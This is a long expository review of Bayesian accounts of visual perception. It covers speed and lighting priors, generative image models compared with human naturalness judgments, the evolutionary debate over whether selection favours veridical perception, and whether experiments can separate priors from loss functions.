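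Rideaux and Welchman discovered the link between low contrast and slow speed by training MotionNet, a small artificial neural network, to report the speed and direction of moving patches of 200 photographs. All eight speeds were equally common in the training, which therefore gave no basis for a slow-speed prior. The network nevertheless gave lower speeds for fainter patterns, and it reproduced the illusion of the thin rhombus. Networks trained on images with the link reversed, so that slow patches had more contrast than fast ones, gave higher speeds for fainter patterns. Blurring the training images, which makes neighbouring points more alike, strengthened the bias toward slowness, and sharpening them weakened it. Rideaux and Welchman also trained networks in a "slow world", where slow sequences were up to twice as common as fast ones, and in a "fast world" with the proportions reversed.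 Both kinds gave lower speeds for fainter patterns.

Bayes' rule gives the same result without a slow-speed prior. Suppose 60 per cent of slow patches and 40 per cent of fast ones are faint, and the two speeds are equally common. A faint patch is then slow with probability 0.6 and a bold one with probability 0.4. If fast patches are twice as common as slow ones, the probabilities fall to 0.43 and 0.25, but the faint patch is still more likely than the bold one to be slow. The perceived slowing comes from the likelihood, so an observer who shows it may have a prior of any shape. On this account the observer's model would still match the environment, but the match would be in the likelihood, whereas Weiss and colleagues proposed that it was in the prior.

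Rideaux and Welchman then tested eight people. They reasoned that a slow-speed prior should make any unreliable motion look slower, even at full contrast. They made motion less reliable either by reducing the contrast from 50 to 10 per cent or by keeping the contrast the same and varying the speed randomly from frame to frame around the same average. The low-contrast stripes looked slower, but the stripes with varying speed did not look reliably slower, even though people's judgments of them varied more and a prior should therefore have affected them more. Scatter in the image did pull perceived orientation toward the common values, which makes the lack of a reliable effect on speed more informative.

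The evidence has gaps, though. Jittery stripes move quickly at some moments, which might raise their apparent speed and hide a bias toward slow speeds. The correlation between speed and contrast was only 0.19, so an observer who knew about it should not rely heavily on contrast. The network also learned from patches that slid across a window, a cruder kind of motion than a walking person sees. I think the experiment shows that the apparent slowing of faint patterns is poor evidence for a slow-speed prior, but not that people lack one.

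### Light from above

Sotiropoulos and Seriès (2015), in *Probabilistic Inference and Bayesian Priors in Visual Perception*, note that other animals, like people, assume light from above when they judge shape from shading. This assumption is sensible because light from the sun, the sky and most lamps comes from above. Mamassian and Goutcher found that people, whether left-handed or right-handed, judge shape as if the light came from 26 degrees to the left of vertical on average. A person who faces in every direction over a day has the sun on the right as often as on the left, so the outdoor environment does not obviously explain the leftward bias.

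The tilt reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose that real light directions spread around vertical with a standard deviation of 40 degrees (an invented figure), and that an observer judges bumps and dents from shading alone. An observer who expects light from directly above will be right 97.6 per cent of the time, and one who expects it from 26 degrees to the left will be right 94.3 per cent of the time. Natural selection and learning would do little to correct a bias with such a small effect.

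A mismatched prior probably matters even less outside the laboratory, because images usually contain other evidence about the light. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris showed people shapes in scenes where cues such as shading and shadows indicated a different light direction from the one they expected. People compromised between the two directions but gave the prior surprisingly little weight, and barely visible cues could override it.

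Directions combine like arrows placed end to end, with each arrow's length showing the strength of the evidence. If the prior points 26 degrees to the left and a shadow indicates light from 60 degrees to the right, arrows of equal length give an estimate of 17 degrees to the right. If the shadow's arrow is four times as long, the estimate is 46 degrees to the right. An observer who used only the prior would estimate 26 degrees to the left whatever the shadow.

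A weak prior that light comes from above may suit natural lighting. Morgenstern, Geisler and Murray (2014), in *Human Vision Is Attuned to the Diffuseness of Natural Light*, measured light from many directions at once in hundreds of real places. They found that natural light was usually directional enough to override the assumption that it comes from above. Earlier estimates of how diffuse people assume light to be also fell within the range they measured. People's expectations therefore match real lighting well in how diffuse it is, roughly in its average direction, and badly in their leftward tilt.

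### What changes with experience

If a prior comes from experience, new experience should be able to change it. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, let people touch the bumps and dents they were looking at. People could see the difference between bumps and dents only from their shading, and what they felt was consistent with light from a different direction than they had assumed. After this training, they judged shapes by sight alone as if the light had moved toward the new direction. Their judgements also shifted in a different task, about how light or dark a surface was.

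The transfer from shape to lightness judgements is some of the best evidence that people have a separate lighting prior that different judgements share. If people had only memorised which pictures went with bumps, the training would not have affected their judgements of lightness. An expectation about where light comes from should affect both, since an observer needs it to work out either shape or surface colour from shading.

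Expectations about motion can change quickly too. Sotiropoulos and Seriès describe an experiment in which some directions of motion appeared more often than others. Participants soon became better at detecting the common directions and saw other directions as closer to the common ones than they really were. Sometimes they reported a common direction when the screen showed no motion. They did not realise they had learned anything.

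People's priors about speed have been harder to change. In the experiment by Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, four in five trials used the two faster speeds, to try to shift people's priors toward fast motion. The same group had reported in 2011 that changing people's expectations about speed could alter the direction in which they saw things move. In the later experiment, after five daily sessions of about an hour, the effect of contrast on perceived speed had changed in most participants, but not steadily or in any consistent direction. At the slower speeds, where exposure to fast motion should have mattered most, only one person showed a reliable change.

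Training would hardly change the expectations of an observer who gave every scene equal weight. Five days of trials added up to about an hour and a half of moving stripes, while a 25-year-old has been awake for roughly 146,000 hours. By this standard, the speed results look normal and the lighting results are surprising. People who can revise their expectations about light in a short training session must be giving recent experience far more weight than its share of their lifetime experience.

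One explanation is that people learn about the place they are in. In *Learning Different Light Prior Distributions for Different Contexts*, Kerrigan and Adams (2013) used touch to train people under red and green light, with the green light coming from a slightly different direction. After a few hours, people assumed a different light direction for each colour. This resembles the result of the lighting survey, in which the four observers' probabilities depended on what they knew about the scene. Sotiropoulos and Seriès similarly distinguish structural expectations, which come from long experience of the world, from contextual ones, which depend on the situation.

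Touch also differs from passive exposure because it can reveal an observer's mistakes. Someone who sees a bump and feels a dent knows something was wrong, whereas someone watching drifting stripes has no independent measure of their speed. But this can't be the whole explanation, since people learned the common directions of motion without touching anything.

A claim that a prior matches the environment has to specify a place and a period. People who rely on expectations learned over a lifetime may do badly in a laboratory, but if they adopted the laboratory's statistics at once, they would do badly after leaving.

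### Learned image models as priors

Counting edges or speeds gives the frequencies of one feature at a time. Generative image models, which produce pictures from text prompts, learn regularities of whole images from very large collections of pictures. If human priors match the visual world, such a model might roughly approximate them.

In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 generative models, 16 for still images and 9 for video. Most such models learn by predicting the random noise added to a picture, or something equivalent. A model's average error on a new picture is a rough measure of how improbable the picture is under that model. Fukiage compared these errors with people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how natural each picture looked.

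The raw errors depend heavily on how complicated a picture is, so removing a shadow from under an object could lower the error while making the scene physically unnatural. Fukiage therefore used pairs of pictures with nearly the same content and measured how much higher the error was for the one that contained something wrong.

In the first set, 143 people rated 140 faces, upright and upside down, with and without the eyes and mouth flipped. In the Thatcher illusion, people find a flipped mouth grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice it when the whole face is upside down. The models' errors showed the same pattern. In the second set, 105 people rated computer-rendered scenes in which Fukiage had mirrored the shadows, the reflections or the central object, which made the lighting inconsistent. The models' errors rose most for many of the changes that people disliked most, and the agreement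 also held for individual pictures. For the best models, the correlation between the rise in error and the fall in people's ratings was 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for lighting.

These are high correlations for systems not trained on human ratings, and the best models did better than standard measures of image quality and networks trained to recognise images. But a correlation of 0.64 means the model accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in people's judgements of lighting, and these were the best results among 25 models. The models and people also disagreed about some changes. People noticed small mismatches in the colour of reflections, but the models' responses to them decreased. The video models saw each still picture repeated as a short clip, so the study did not test expectations about speed.

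Even perfect agreement would not show that such a model captures a human prior, because the model estimates p(I), the probability of an image, whereas a prior is the probability of a scene. In the example of the shaded disc, the observer who gave light from above a probability of 0.8 assigned the image a probability of 0.5. An observer who gives light from above a probability of 0.2 also assigns the image a probability of 0.5 (0.1 + 0.4). The two observers find the picture equally natural, although one sees a bump and the other a dent.

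## Would natural selection favour accurate perception?

On the standard account, natural selection partly explains why people's priors match their surroundings. Hoffman and his collaborators reject this explanation because of the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem and their evolutionary simulations. In most of the simulations, "veridical" means only that percepts preserve the order of quantities in the world, so an animal that sees just "little" and "much" can qualify.

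### An opponent that discards information

In the theorem, the Truth strategy picks the most probable world state for each percept and only then uses the payoffs. Prakash and colleagues justify this rule by correctly noting that it gives the highest probability of picking the true state. In Bayesian decision theory, however, an observer chooses actions by averaging payoffs over the whole posterior, as the rival strategy, Fitness-only, does. In the example of the three foods, a Bayesian observer would therefore make the same winning choice as Fitness-only, even though all its hypotheses are about foods.

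Prakash and colleagues answer that a loss function, unlike a fitness function, scores estimates. But a Bayesian can also assign gains to actions. For example, the gain from eating whatever produced percept 2 is the fitness that the food turns out to provide.

Their other answer is that the theorem counts against the idea that perception infers states of the world. The theorem gives little support to that conclusion, because the winning strategy uses the probability of every world state.

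Natural selection could instead build in a preference for percept 2, without the animal having to consider the foods. This would work while the payoffs stayed the same. Suppose an illness makes food A worthless and raises the value of food B to 10, while food C is still worth 3. Percept 1 is now worth (1 × 0 + 9 × 10 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 7.6 on average and percept 2 is worth 3.8, so the animal with the built-in preference chooses badly. An animal that knows the probabilities of the foods can work out that percept 1 is now better. Prakash and colleagues apply their theorem to changing payoffs too, but a Fitness-only animal then needs either the posterior, to recalculate the values, or a separate built-in preference for every condition it might be in.

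*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) makes a related distinction between tasks that animals can do with shortcuts and tasks that require an internal model of reality. It puts visual perception in the second group.

### Few percepts or false ones

Unlike the theorem, the simulations compare animals with different percepts. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* argues that one of these comparisons was unfair. Both animals had four percepts, but the "veridical" animal's two middle categories lay on either side of the best quantity, so it could not make the distinctions that mattered to its payoff.

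A critic named Hummel made a similar charge, that the truthful strategies in the simulations were straw men. Hoffman and his colleagues replied in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that they had classified every possible definition of veridical perception and "tested the whole gamut of possibilities", and that none could compete with percepts sufficiently tuned to fitness.

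The number of percepts still matters. In the territories example, an observer who saw quantities in their true order needed eight colours to earn almost as much as one with four fitness-tuned colours. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works out every case in a tiny world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the task is to name the first digit, an observer who groups the states by first digit has one bit of information and is always right. An observer who can't tell 00 from 10 but recognises the other two states has 1.5 bits on average, but is right at most 75 per cent of the time.

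So an observer with less information can score higher, but only if it makes some distinctions that the better-informed observer doesn't. Adding distinctions to the ones an observer already makes never lowers its best possible score, because it can ignore the additions. The four states can be grouped in 15 ways, which makes 105 pairs of groupings. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared each pair on seven goals, each made up of one or more tasks. The grouping with more information could score higher in 296 of the 735 comparisons, and the grouping with less could score higher in 60. The rest were ties or involved equal amounts of information.

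The ranking can reverse if taking in information reduces the payoff. An observer who can't tell any of the states apart is right half the time. One who recognises a single state gets 0.81 bits of information and can be right 75 per cent of the time, but is worse off overall if each bit reduces the payoff by more than 0.31 units, where a correct answer is worth one unit. Truthful percepts therefore do worse when the observer can have only a few, or when extra ones reduce the payoff too much, but neither condition makes seeing the truth harmful in itself.

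### One way of seeing, many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, questioned the use of a single payoff function. They describe a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. A frog that saw only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs" would do well until it was hungry, because the larvae it eats live in fresh water, which would look the same to it as very salty water.

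The effect can be calculated for a case with 11 levels of salt. Their values for eggs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, a payoff function that Berke and colleagues give as an example. Their values for feeding are 15, 20, 19, 15, 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a third need has the feeding values in reverse order. The values for feeding and the third need are invented. One frog sees the five middle levels in one colour and the rest in another. A second frog sees the five lowest levels in one colour and the six highest in another. For each need, both frogs know which colour is better on average, and the table gives that colour's average payoff.

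| Need | Frog tuned to eggs | Frog that sees "low" and "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Feeding | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| Third need, best in salty water | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| Average | 11.9 | 13.7 |

Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each run began with 1,000 agents, and each agent had a random map from 11 quantities of a resource to two colours, red and green. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an agent saw between 2 and 11 options, knew the payoff function for that round, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and took an option of that colour. Agents had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each colour in an inherited map had a one in a thousand chance of switching. The payoff functions were smooth curves with a peak. Berke and colleagues excluded functions that only rose or only fell, because these trivially make an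 interface truthful.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of payoff functions, with 1,500 generations in each run. A map counted as veridical if all the red quantities were smaller than all the green ones, or the reverse. With one payoff function, a veridical map was the most common at the end of 8 per cent of runs. With five functions the figure was 12 per cent, with 200 it was more than half, and with 2,000 it was 97 per cent. Only about one in a hundred of the 2,048 possible maps is veridical, so chance can't explain the rise. With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of surviving agents divided the quantities into groups of five and six. Another 11 per cent had a map that differed from a veridical one only in the colour of an extreme quantity.

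Two goals were enough to produce a veridical map if they differed sharply. When the two payoff functions were almost identical, 90 per cent of runs produced a non-veridical map. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent produced a veridical one, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did. In 2012, Hoffman and Singh had seen "no principled reason" why multiple fitness functions should lead to veridical perception, but they left the question open until someone modelled it.

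The results depend on an assumption that goals can't change what an animal sees. The agents' actions could still change with their goals, because only the colours were fixed. If a pool could look one way to a hungry frog and another way to a frog with eggs to lay, each need could have its own interface, and selection would no longer favour accurate perception. The best-known evidence for the assumption is that illusions persist when people know about them. A 1999 study seemed to contradict it by reporting that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But the effect vanished when later experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that the original participants had guessed the study's hypothesis. Berke and colleagues accept that the assumption is controversial and present their argument as conditional on it.

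Berke and colleagues also assume that similar quantities have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random from one quantity to the next, they would expect every map to be equally common. This is their main difference from Prakash and colleagues, who counted payoff functions and gave each the same weight, however irregular. Berke and colleagues argue that an animal would have no reason to perceive a dimension that had no regular connection to its fitness. Their assumption seems more realistic for quantities such as salt, food or temperature. Another limitation is that an animal with as many perceptual dimensions as goals could devote one dimension to each goal, and would then be under no pressure to perceive truthfully.

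### The distinctions that an animal's tasks require

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint, supplies a mathematical theory of the same effect. It starts from how differently an animal's tasks value two states of the world, w₁ and w₂:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

where f(w) is the value of state w for a task, and more frequent or more important tasks count for more. The tasks separate two states if σ² is above zero, so that at least some tasks that matter value them differently. An animal with a single fixed way of seeing loses something whenever it confuses two separated states, and it loses more when σ² is larger. It loses nothing by confusing states that its tasks don't separate. With enough percepts, the best way of seeing is therefore one that keeps exactly the distinctions that the tasks require. Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality.

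Adding tasks can create new distinctions but can't remove old ones, as the frog shows. The egg payoffs are symmetrical, so the lowest and highest levels of salt are both worth 0, the next pair inward are both worth 2, and so on. Six percepts are enough for a frog that only lays eggs. The feeding payoffs differ between the two levels in every pair, so a frog that also feeds needs 11. If the two tasks are equally common, σ² is (0² + 15²) / 2 = 112.5 for the lowest and highest levels and (2² + 0²) / 2 = 2 for the two highest, so confusing fresh water with brine does far more harm than confusing two kinds of brine.

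With one task, this theory predicts Hoffman's result, because an animal that sees only differences in payoff loses no payoff. But an animal with enough percepts to see every state does equally well. Dalla Riva concludes that in this case the interface wins through mutation among equally fit maps, not by being more accurate about payoffs. With many tasks and only two percepts, no map can distinguish 11 quantities, and the theory predicts the division that loses the least payoff. This fits the approximately even split into low and high that Berke and colleagues found.

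Dalla Riva also simulated animals with as many percepts as there were states. When the tasks separated all the states widely in value, about 65 per cent of the population evolved a distinct percept for every state. When some states differed only slightly in value, almost none did, even though their errors were smaller on average. Natural selection was too weak to maintain such slight distinctions against mutation. Low error is therefore poor evidence of veridical perception. Dalla Riva adds that mutation may not be able to reach the best map, and that Hoffman's result would hold again if animals could change their percepts with each task.

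Ecological veridicality is weaker than the property Berke and colleagues tested. A frog would have it even if it saw the 11 levels of salt as 11 unrelated colours in no particular order. In Hoffman and Singh's classification, that frog has an interface with enough icons to tell every state apart. The theory explains why an animal with many goals would make many distinctions, but not why its percepts would resemble the world in any other way.

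### Knowing which way to go

Barton Anderson objected that order matters when an animal has to regulate something, in one of the commentaries that *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review* published alongside the interface theory in 2015. If both too much and too little of something are harmful, an animal needs to know which problem it has. Anderson argued that Hoffman and colleagues had considered only adaptation by evolution and ignored the adjustments that animals make during their lives.

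Suppose an animal's blood can have 11 levels of salt, with the same payoffs as the frog's eggs, and the animal can raise or lower the level one step at a time. An animal that sees "low" for the five lowest levels and "high" for the rest corrects in the right direction until it alternates between levels worth 19 and 20. An animal that sees "bad" for the three levels at each end and "good" for the five in between has to guess which way to go when it sees "bad". Once it sees "good", it has no reason to continue and may stop at a level worth 15.

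The interface theory can partly answer this. The second animal could learn by trial and error, drinking and seeing whether the colour improved. From the lowest level, though, it could take several steps in the right direction without seeing any change. Fitness in Hoffman's framework also depends on the action. Drinking water is worth more the saltier the blood is, so a percept tuned to the value of drinking would rank salt levels in their true order. Selection for fitness alone can therefore produce percepts that preserve the true order. Anderson similarly concluded that one can accept the role of fitness in evolution without accepting what the interface theory infers about reality.

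The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, that animals also need facts about the world when they have to combine several signals to find out what is useful. Suppose fruit is good to eat if it is yellow and soft or green and hard, and that all four combinations of colour and firmness are equally common. Half the fruit of each colour is good, so colour alone does not indicate whether a fruit is good, and the same is true of firmness. An animal that kept only the useful part of each signal would discard both and could only guess. To find good fruit, it has to register both properties before it combines them. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues include a task with the same structure, in which an observer judges whether two digits differ. An observer who knows only one of the digits is right half the time.

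An interface theorist can reply that the animal may end up seeing only "good" or "bad". That would be enough for an animal whose only use for the fruit is eating it. If it has other uses for yellow or soft things, the argument from many goals applies again.

### When the payoffs change

In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception. Critical Realism as an Empirically Testable Hypothesis*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021) focus mainly on environmental change. In their example, sparrows prefer to catch big worms, so a mutation that makes worms much smaller spreads. A sparrow whose percepts track what used to be the best number of worms will now eat too little, while one that sees the number and size of the worms can move to a better place.

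They offer two models. In one, two features of the environment, x and y, rise and fall at different rates, and their usefulness is

U = x + y − xy / I

where I is a constant that determines how strongly the two features interact. The interface animal always assumes the value that U had at the start. The realist animal sees x and y as they change but ignores the interaction, so it estimates U as x + y. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that the realist is closer to the true usefulness at every later time.

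This claim is too strong. If both features start at 1, I is 10 and y varies at nine tenths of the speed of x, the interface animal is closer for about the first twentieth of a cycle, and then the realist is closer. The comparison also favours the realist by design, because the interface animal never updates its value, whereas Prakash and colleagues would give that animal the current payoffs at every moment. The real disagreement is about what an animal could know about its current payoffs without seeing the features that determine them, and neither model settles it.

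The other model asks how much an animal should learn about its environment. Of N facts that might matter, it learns K, and learning becomes very expensive as K approaches N. Each generation brings f harmful changes, each of which costs the animal w if it doesn't know the relevant fact. With c as the unit cost of learning, the best number of facts to learn is

K = N × (1 − √(c / (f × w)))

If c equals w, an animal facing one harmful change per generation should learn nothing, one facing four should learn half of the facts, and one facing 100 should learn nine tenths. Angelucci and colleagues call the result partial because the model leaves out helpful changes and treats facts as unconnected. The model also assumes that the animal's knowledge consists of true facts about the world, and predicts only how much of it the animal should have. It therefore supports accurate perception only if that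 assumption holds.

### What counts as veridical

In their 2015 commentaries, Jonathan Cohen and Shimon Edelman objected to the Hoffman group's definition of a veridical percept as one that preserves the structure of some part of the world. Philosophers have other definitions, including ones based on how reliably a percept indicates something. The observer who divided territories by fitness, for example, saw green whenever the quantity was close to 25 or 75. If green means "close to 25 or 75", that observer's percepts were true and reliable, although they did not preserve order. Edelman's title, *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, indicates that he thinks there is more than one kind of perceptual truth.

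Hoffman and his colleagues point out that they did not invent the strong notion. Their reply to Hummel cites the vision scientist Stephen Palmer's textbook definition of illusion, which assumes that normal perception is veridical. This is a fair reply to anyone who denies that vision scientists hold the view, but it doesn't show that percepts that fail the group's test are false in every other sense.

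The Psychonomic Society commentary *Mind that Epistemic Gap! Perceptions Reside Within, not Outside of, Reality* argues that even the interface theory implies that percepts correspond to the world, because fitness depends on the world and percepts tuned to fitness therefore represent something about it. Hoffman's group can accept this much, since they deny that percepts share the world's structure but not that percepts depend on the world.

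Feldman wrote a commentary on Bayesian inference and truth. He views priors as beliefs, so on his account a Bayesian observer does not need a true model. A result against truthful perception would therefore count against the standard account's claim that the brain's model matches the world, but not against Bayes' rule. Hoffman's group also keeps Bayes' rule.

Anderson proposed a more modest definition of veridical perception. Nobody can compare a percept with the world as it is apart from all observation, so he suggested comparing the categories people perceive with those a measuring procedure gives. By this definition, Yang and Purves's laser scans could show that people's distance judgments were veridical. Hoffman and Singh's objection that lasers and people share a spatial vocabulary would be true but irrelevant, because the definition requires only that people's judgments agree with the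 measurements.

Hoffman goes much further. He writes that Bayesian theories, Gibson's ecological optics and several of their rivals all treat space, time and shape as suitable terms for describing objective reality, and that the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem proves them wrong. The models in this debate can neither support nor refute that claim. The simulations by Mark and by Berke and colleagues both start with a quantity that really exists and has an order, and then test whether percepts come to preserve that order. They can show when natural selection would favour seeing the order, but not whether distance and shape exist in objective reality.

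## Can an experiment tell what prior a person has?

A simulation of evolution records exactly how each animal sees, but vision scientists have to infer a person's prior from answers such as "the left pattern is faster". Those answers also depend on the person's likelihood and loss function, and different combinations of the three can produce the same answers. Comparing people's priors with photographs or laser scans is therefore only as reliable as the method used to infer the priors.

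### Two observers with the same answers

The observer of faint flashes has a prior that spreads by 10 degrees around straight ahead and readings that scatter by 5. Suppose that each degree of error to the right is three times as bad for this observer as a degree of error to the left. The best estimate is then the point with a quarter of the posterior to its left, which for a bell curve lies 0.67 standard deviations left of the mean. The posterior has a standard deviation of 4.5 degrees, so the observer shifts every estimate 3 degrees to the left. After a reading of 20 degrees, the posterior mean is 16 degrees and the estimate is 13.

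A different observer has the ordinary squared-error loss but expects flashes to centre on a point 15.1 degrees to the left. For the same reading, this observer's estimate is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−15.1) = 13.0

Both observers multiply every reading by 0.8 and subtract 3. They agree on every trial, so more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them. Yet if flashes centre on straight ahead, one observer's prior matches the world and the other's is wrong by 15 degrees.

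Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, give a general rule for losses that grow as some power p of the error. If noise is low and the same on every trial, an observer with loss p₁ and prior₁ gives the same answers as one with loss p₂ and

prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J is the Fisher information, the measure of how precisely the senses register each stimulus. (For an observer who reports the peak of the posterior, p counts as −1.) Suppose that readings of tilted lines scatter half as much at the cardinals as at the diagonals, so that J is four times as large there. An observer with squared-error loss who expects all tilts equally often then gives the same answers as each of the others in this table.

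| Cost of an error | How common the observer expects cardinals to be, relative to diagonals |
|---|---|
| The same for all errors | 0.35 |
| Proportional to the error | 0.71 |
| Proportional to its square | 1 |
| Proportional to its fourth power | 2 |
| Proportional to its eighth power | 8 |

A researcher could conclude from the same data that people expect mostly cardinals, mostly diagonals or neither, depending on the assumed loss. The ambiguity disappears if the senses are equally precise for all stimuli, because J is then constant and every loss of this family implies the same prior. The flash observers' priors remained ambiguous despite constant precision because one observer had a lopsided loss, which the rule does not cover.

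### What separates the prior from the loss

Sensory precision is the easiest of the three components to recover. If people's answers to two slightly different tilts hardly overlap, their senses must register those tilts precisely. Hahn and colleagues prove that the amount of overlap determines J whatever the prior and the loss are. They applied this to an earlier experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, in which people reproduced the orientation of striped patches shown for between 20 milliseconds and a full second. The precision curve had a similar shape at all five durations, with its highest values at vertical and horizontal. The curve resembled both the thresholds from a separate discrimination experiment and the frequencies of orientations in photographs.

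To recover the prior as well, an experimenter must either know the loss or vary the noise. The table gives the flash observers' estimates for a reading of 20 degrees, which show why varying the noise helps.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lopsided loss, prior centred straight ahead | Squared-error loss, prior centred 15.1° left |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 17.9° | 18.7° |
| 5° | 13.0° | 13.0° |
| 10° | 5.2° | 2.5° |
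| 20° | −2.0° | −8.1° |

An asymmetric loss function shifts the estimate in proportion to the width of the posterior, while a misplaced prior shifts it in proportion to the weight on the prior. These shifts grow at different rates as noise increases, so they can cancel at only one noise level.

Hahn and colleagues prove that two low levels of noise are enough to identify the prior, the precision and the power p for almost any smooth prior and precision. The experimenter doesn't need to know how noisy each condition is. Because real experiments have a limited number of trials, Hahn and colleagues also simulated observers and fitted models to the simulated answers. With one noise level, even 40,000 trials did not always reveal the loss. Dividing the same number of trials among four noise levels could help more than doubling the number of trials.

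The orientation experiment supports this. With 2,000 trials from one duration, the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the answers, usually differed by less than 5 between the best and worst losses. With the same number of trials from two very different durations, it could differ by more than 20. Across all 9,936 trials, the best fit came from a high power, such as the eighth, and a nearly flat prior. If a researcher assumed squared error instead, the low-noise rule would suggest a prior in which cardinals are rarer than diagonals, the opposite of what photographs show.

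The nearly flat prior also differs from the priors inferred for the five New York observers, which peaked at the cardinals. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a prior adapts quickly to an experiment, while sensory precision continues to reflect long experience. If so, the participants' prior had adapted to the evenly distributed orientations in the reproduction experiment, while their sensory precision still matched the world outside the laboratory. Other differences between the experiments could also be responsible, since the New York experiment used comparisons and scatter in the image rather than brief exposures.

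Some observers with different priors give the same responses at every noise level. Suppose that two drivers in fog misjudge distance in proportion to the distance, as Weber's law says, and that each has a Gaussian prior over the natural logarithm of distance with a standard deviation of 0.5. One driver expects a median distance of 20 metres and reports the mean of the posterior. The other expects a median of 29.1 metres and reports the peak. For a reading of 40 metres, both report 35.7 metres if the logarithm of the reading has a standard deviation of 0.25, 30.1 metres if it is 0.5, and 25.4 metres if it is 1. If s² is the variance of the posterior over the logarithm, reporting the mean instead of the peak multiplies the first driver's estimate by exp(1.5s²), and the second driver's higher prior median multiplies the other estimate by the same factor.

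This combination is rare among mathematically possible observers but common in models of magnitude. Hahn and colleagues found that it fit the data from an experiment on time intervals well, but that models with different losses fit equally well. They propose giving people a new environment, such as one where intervals cluster around two values. An observer who reports the posterior mean will then sometimes answer between the clusters, while one who reports the posterior peak will not. In simulations, they could identify the loss by combining this change with several noise levels.

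Perceived speed has a related problem. If speed obeyed Weber's law exactly, an observer with a prior proportional to v^(−1.5) who reports the most probable speed would give the same answers at every noise level as one with a prior proportional to v^(−3) who reports the posterior mean. The second observer expects slow speeds much more strongly. The steepness of the priors that Stocker and Simoncelli inferred could therefore depend on their assumption that people report the most probable speed.

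Researchers can check for such problems before collecting any data. In parameter recovery, they invent an observer with a known prior, noise and loss, simulate its answers in the planned experiment, and test whether their fitting procedure recovers the values they chose. In 2014 Luigi Acerbi, Wei Ji Ma and Sethu Vijayakumar developed a systematic version for Bayesian observers. They found that some designs for a timing experiment worked much better than others, and that priors recovered from a speed task were fairly robust. The speed result is compatible with the Weber's law example, in which changing the loss alters the steepness of the preference for slow speeds but doesn't remove the preference.

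The proofs behind these methods assume that a change in noise scales the precision for all stimuli by the same factor. If low contrast also changes how strongly perceived speed responds to real speed, as Yu and colleagues suspect, varying contrast may change more than the noise. Hahn and colleagues found in simulations that the method may still work despite some violations. These methods also assume that the person is a Bayesian observer with a symmetrical loss. A fitted model that fails to reproduce people's biases and scatter would be evidence against this assumption, but a good fit doesn't rule out another kind of observer.

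### The charge of just-so stories

Critics of Bayesian psychology had raised the identification problem years earlier in a blunter form. Suppose someone looks at the shaded disc, bright at the top, and reports a dent. A modeller could explain this by a expectation of light from below. The person could also expect light from above with a probability of 0.8 but think dents more than four times as common as bumps, or consider missing a dent more than four times as bad as missing a bump. Any other answer would also have had a Bayesian explanation. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that, without limits on priors, likelihoods and utilities (the reverse of losses), all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality.

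In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love argued that rational models lack constraints because modellers ignore data about psychological processes and seldom measure the environment that their priors supposedly reflect. The next year, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis accused modellers of choosing their assumptions after seeing the results, so that almost any behaviour could come out as nearly optimal.

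Bowers and Davis's visual example is the prior for slow speeds. They object that Weiss and colleagues made the response to contrast level off only to fit the data, and that Stocker and Simoncelli were willing to let the prior rise at high speeds for the same reason. They also question whether an ideal observer would have one prior for all movement. An oncoming car and a leaf in the wind move at quite different speeds, and other Bayesian models give different categories different priors.

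In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that the critics confuse a framework with a model. A particular model, with a stated prior, likelihood and loss, makes predictions that can fail. The Bayesian framework can't be refuted in the same way, but neither can the germ theory of disease or the idea that thought emerges from networks of simple units, and such frameworks survive by producing useful models. Griffiths and colleagues add that network models have just as much freedom, for example in their architecture and training, and that Bayesian models only seem more flexible because modellers have to state their assumptions openly.

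They also deny that the aim is usually to show that people are optimal. On their account, a Bayesian model describes the problem people are solving and explains their behaviour by how well it solves that problem, just as aerodynamics explains the shape of a wing without describing the bird's muscles. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues similarly replied that the "fundamentalism" Jones and Love attacked does not exist, since Bayesian researchers do study mental processes, measure environments and compare models.

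In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that a good fit is poor evidence for a model's particular prior and likelihood, because another pair would probably fit as well. They deny having said that Bayesian models have more freedom than other models. They also cite the titles of published papers, such as *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* by Weiss and colleagues, as evidence that modellers do claim optimality.

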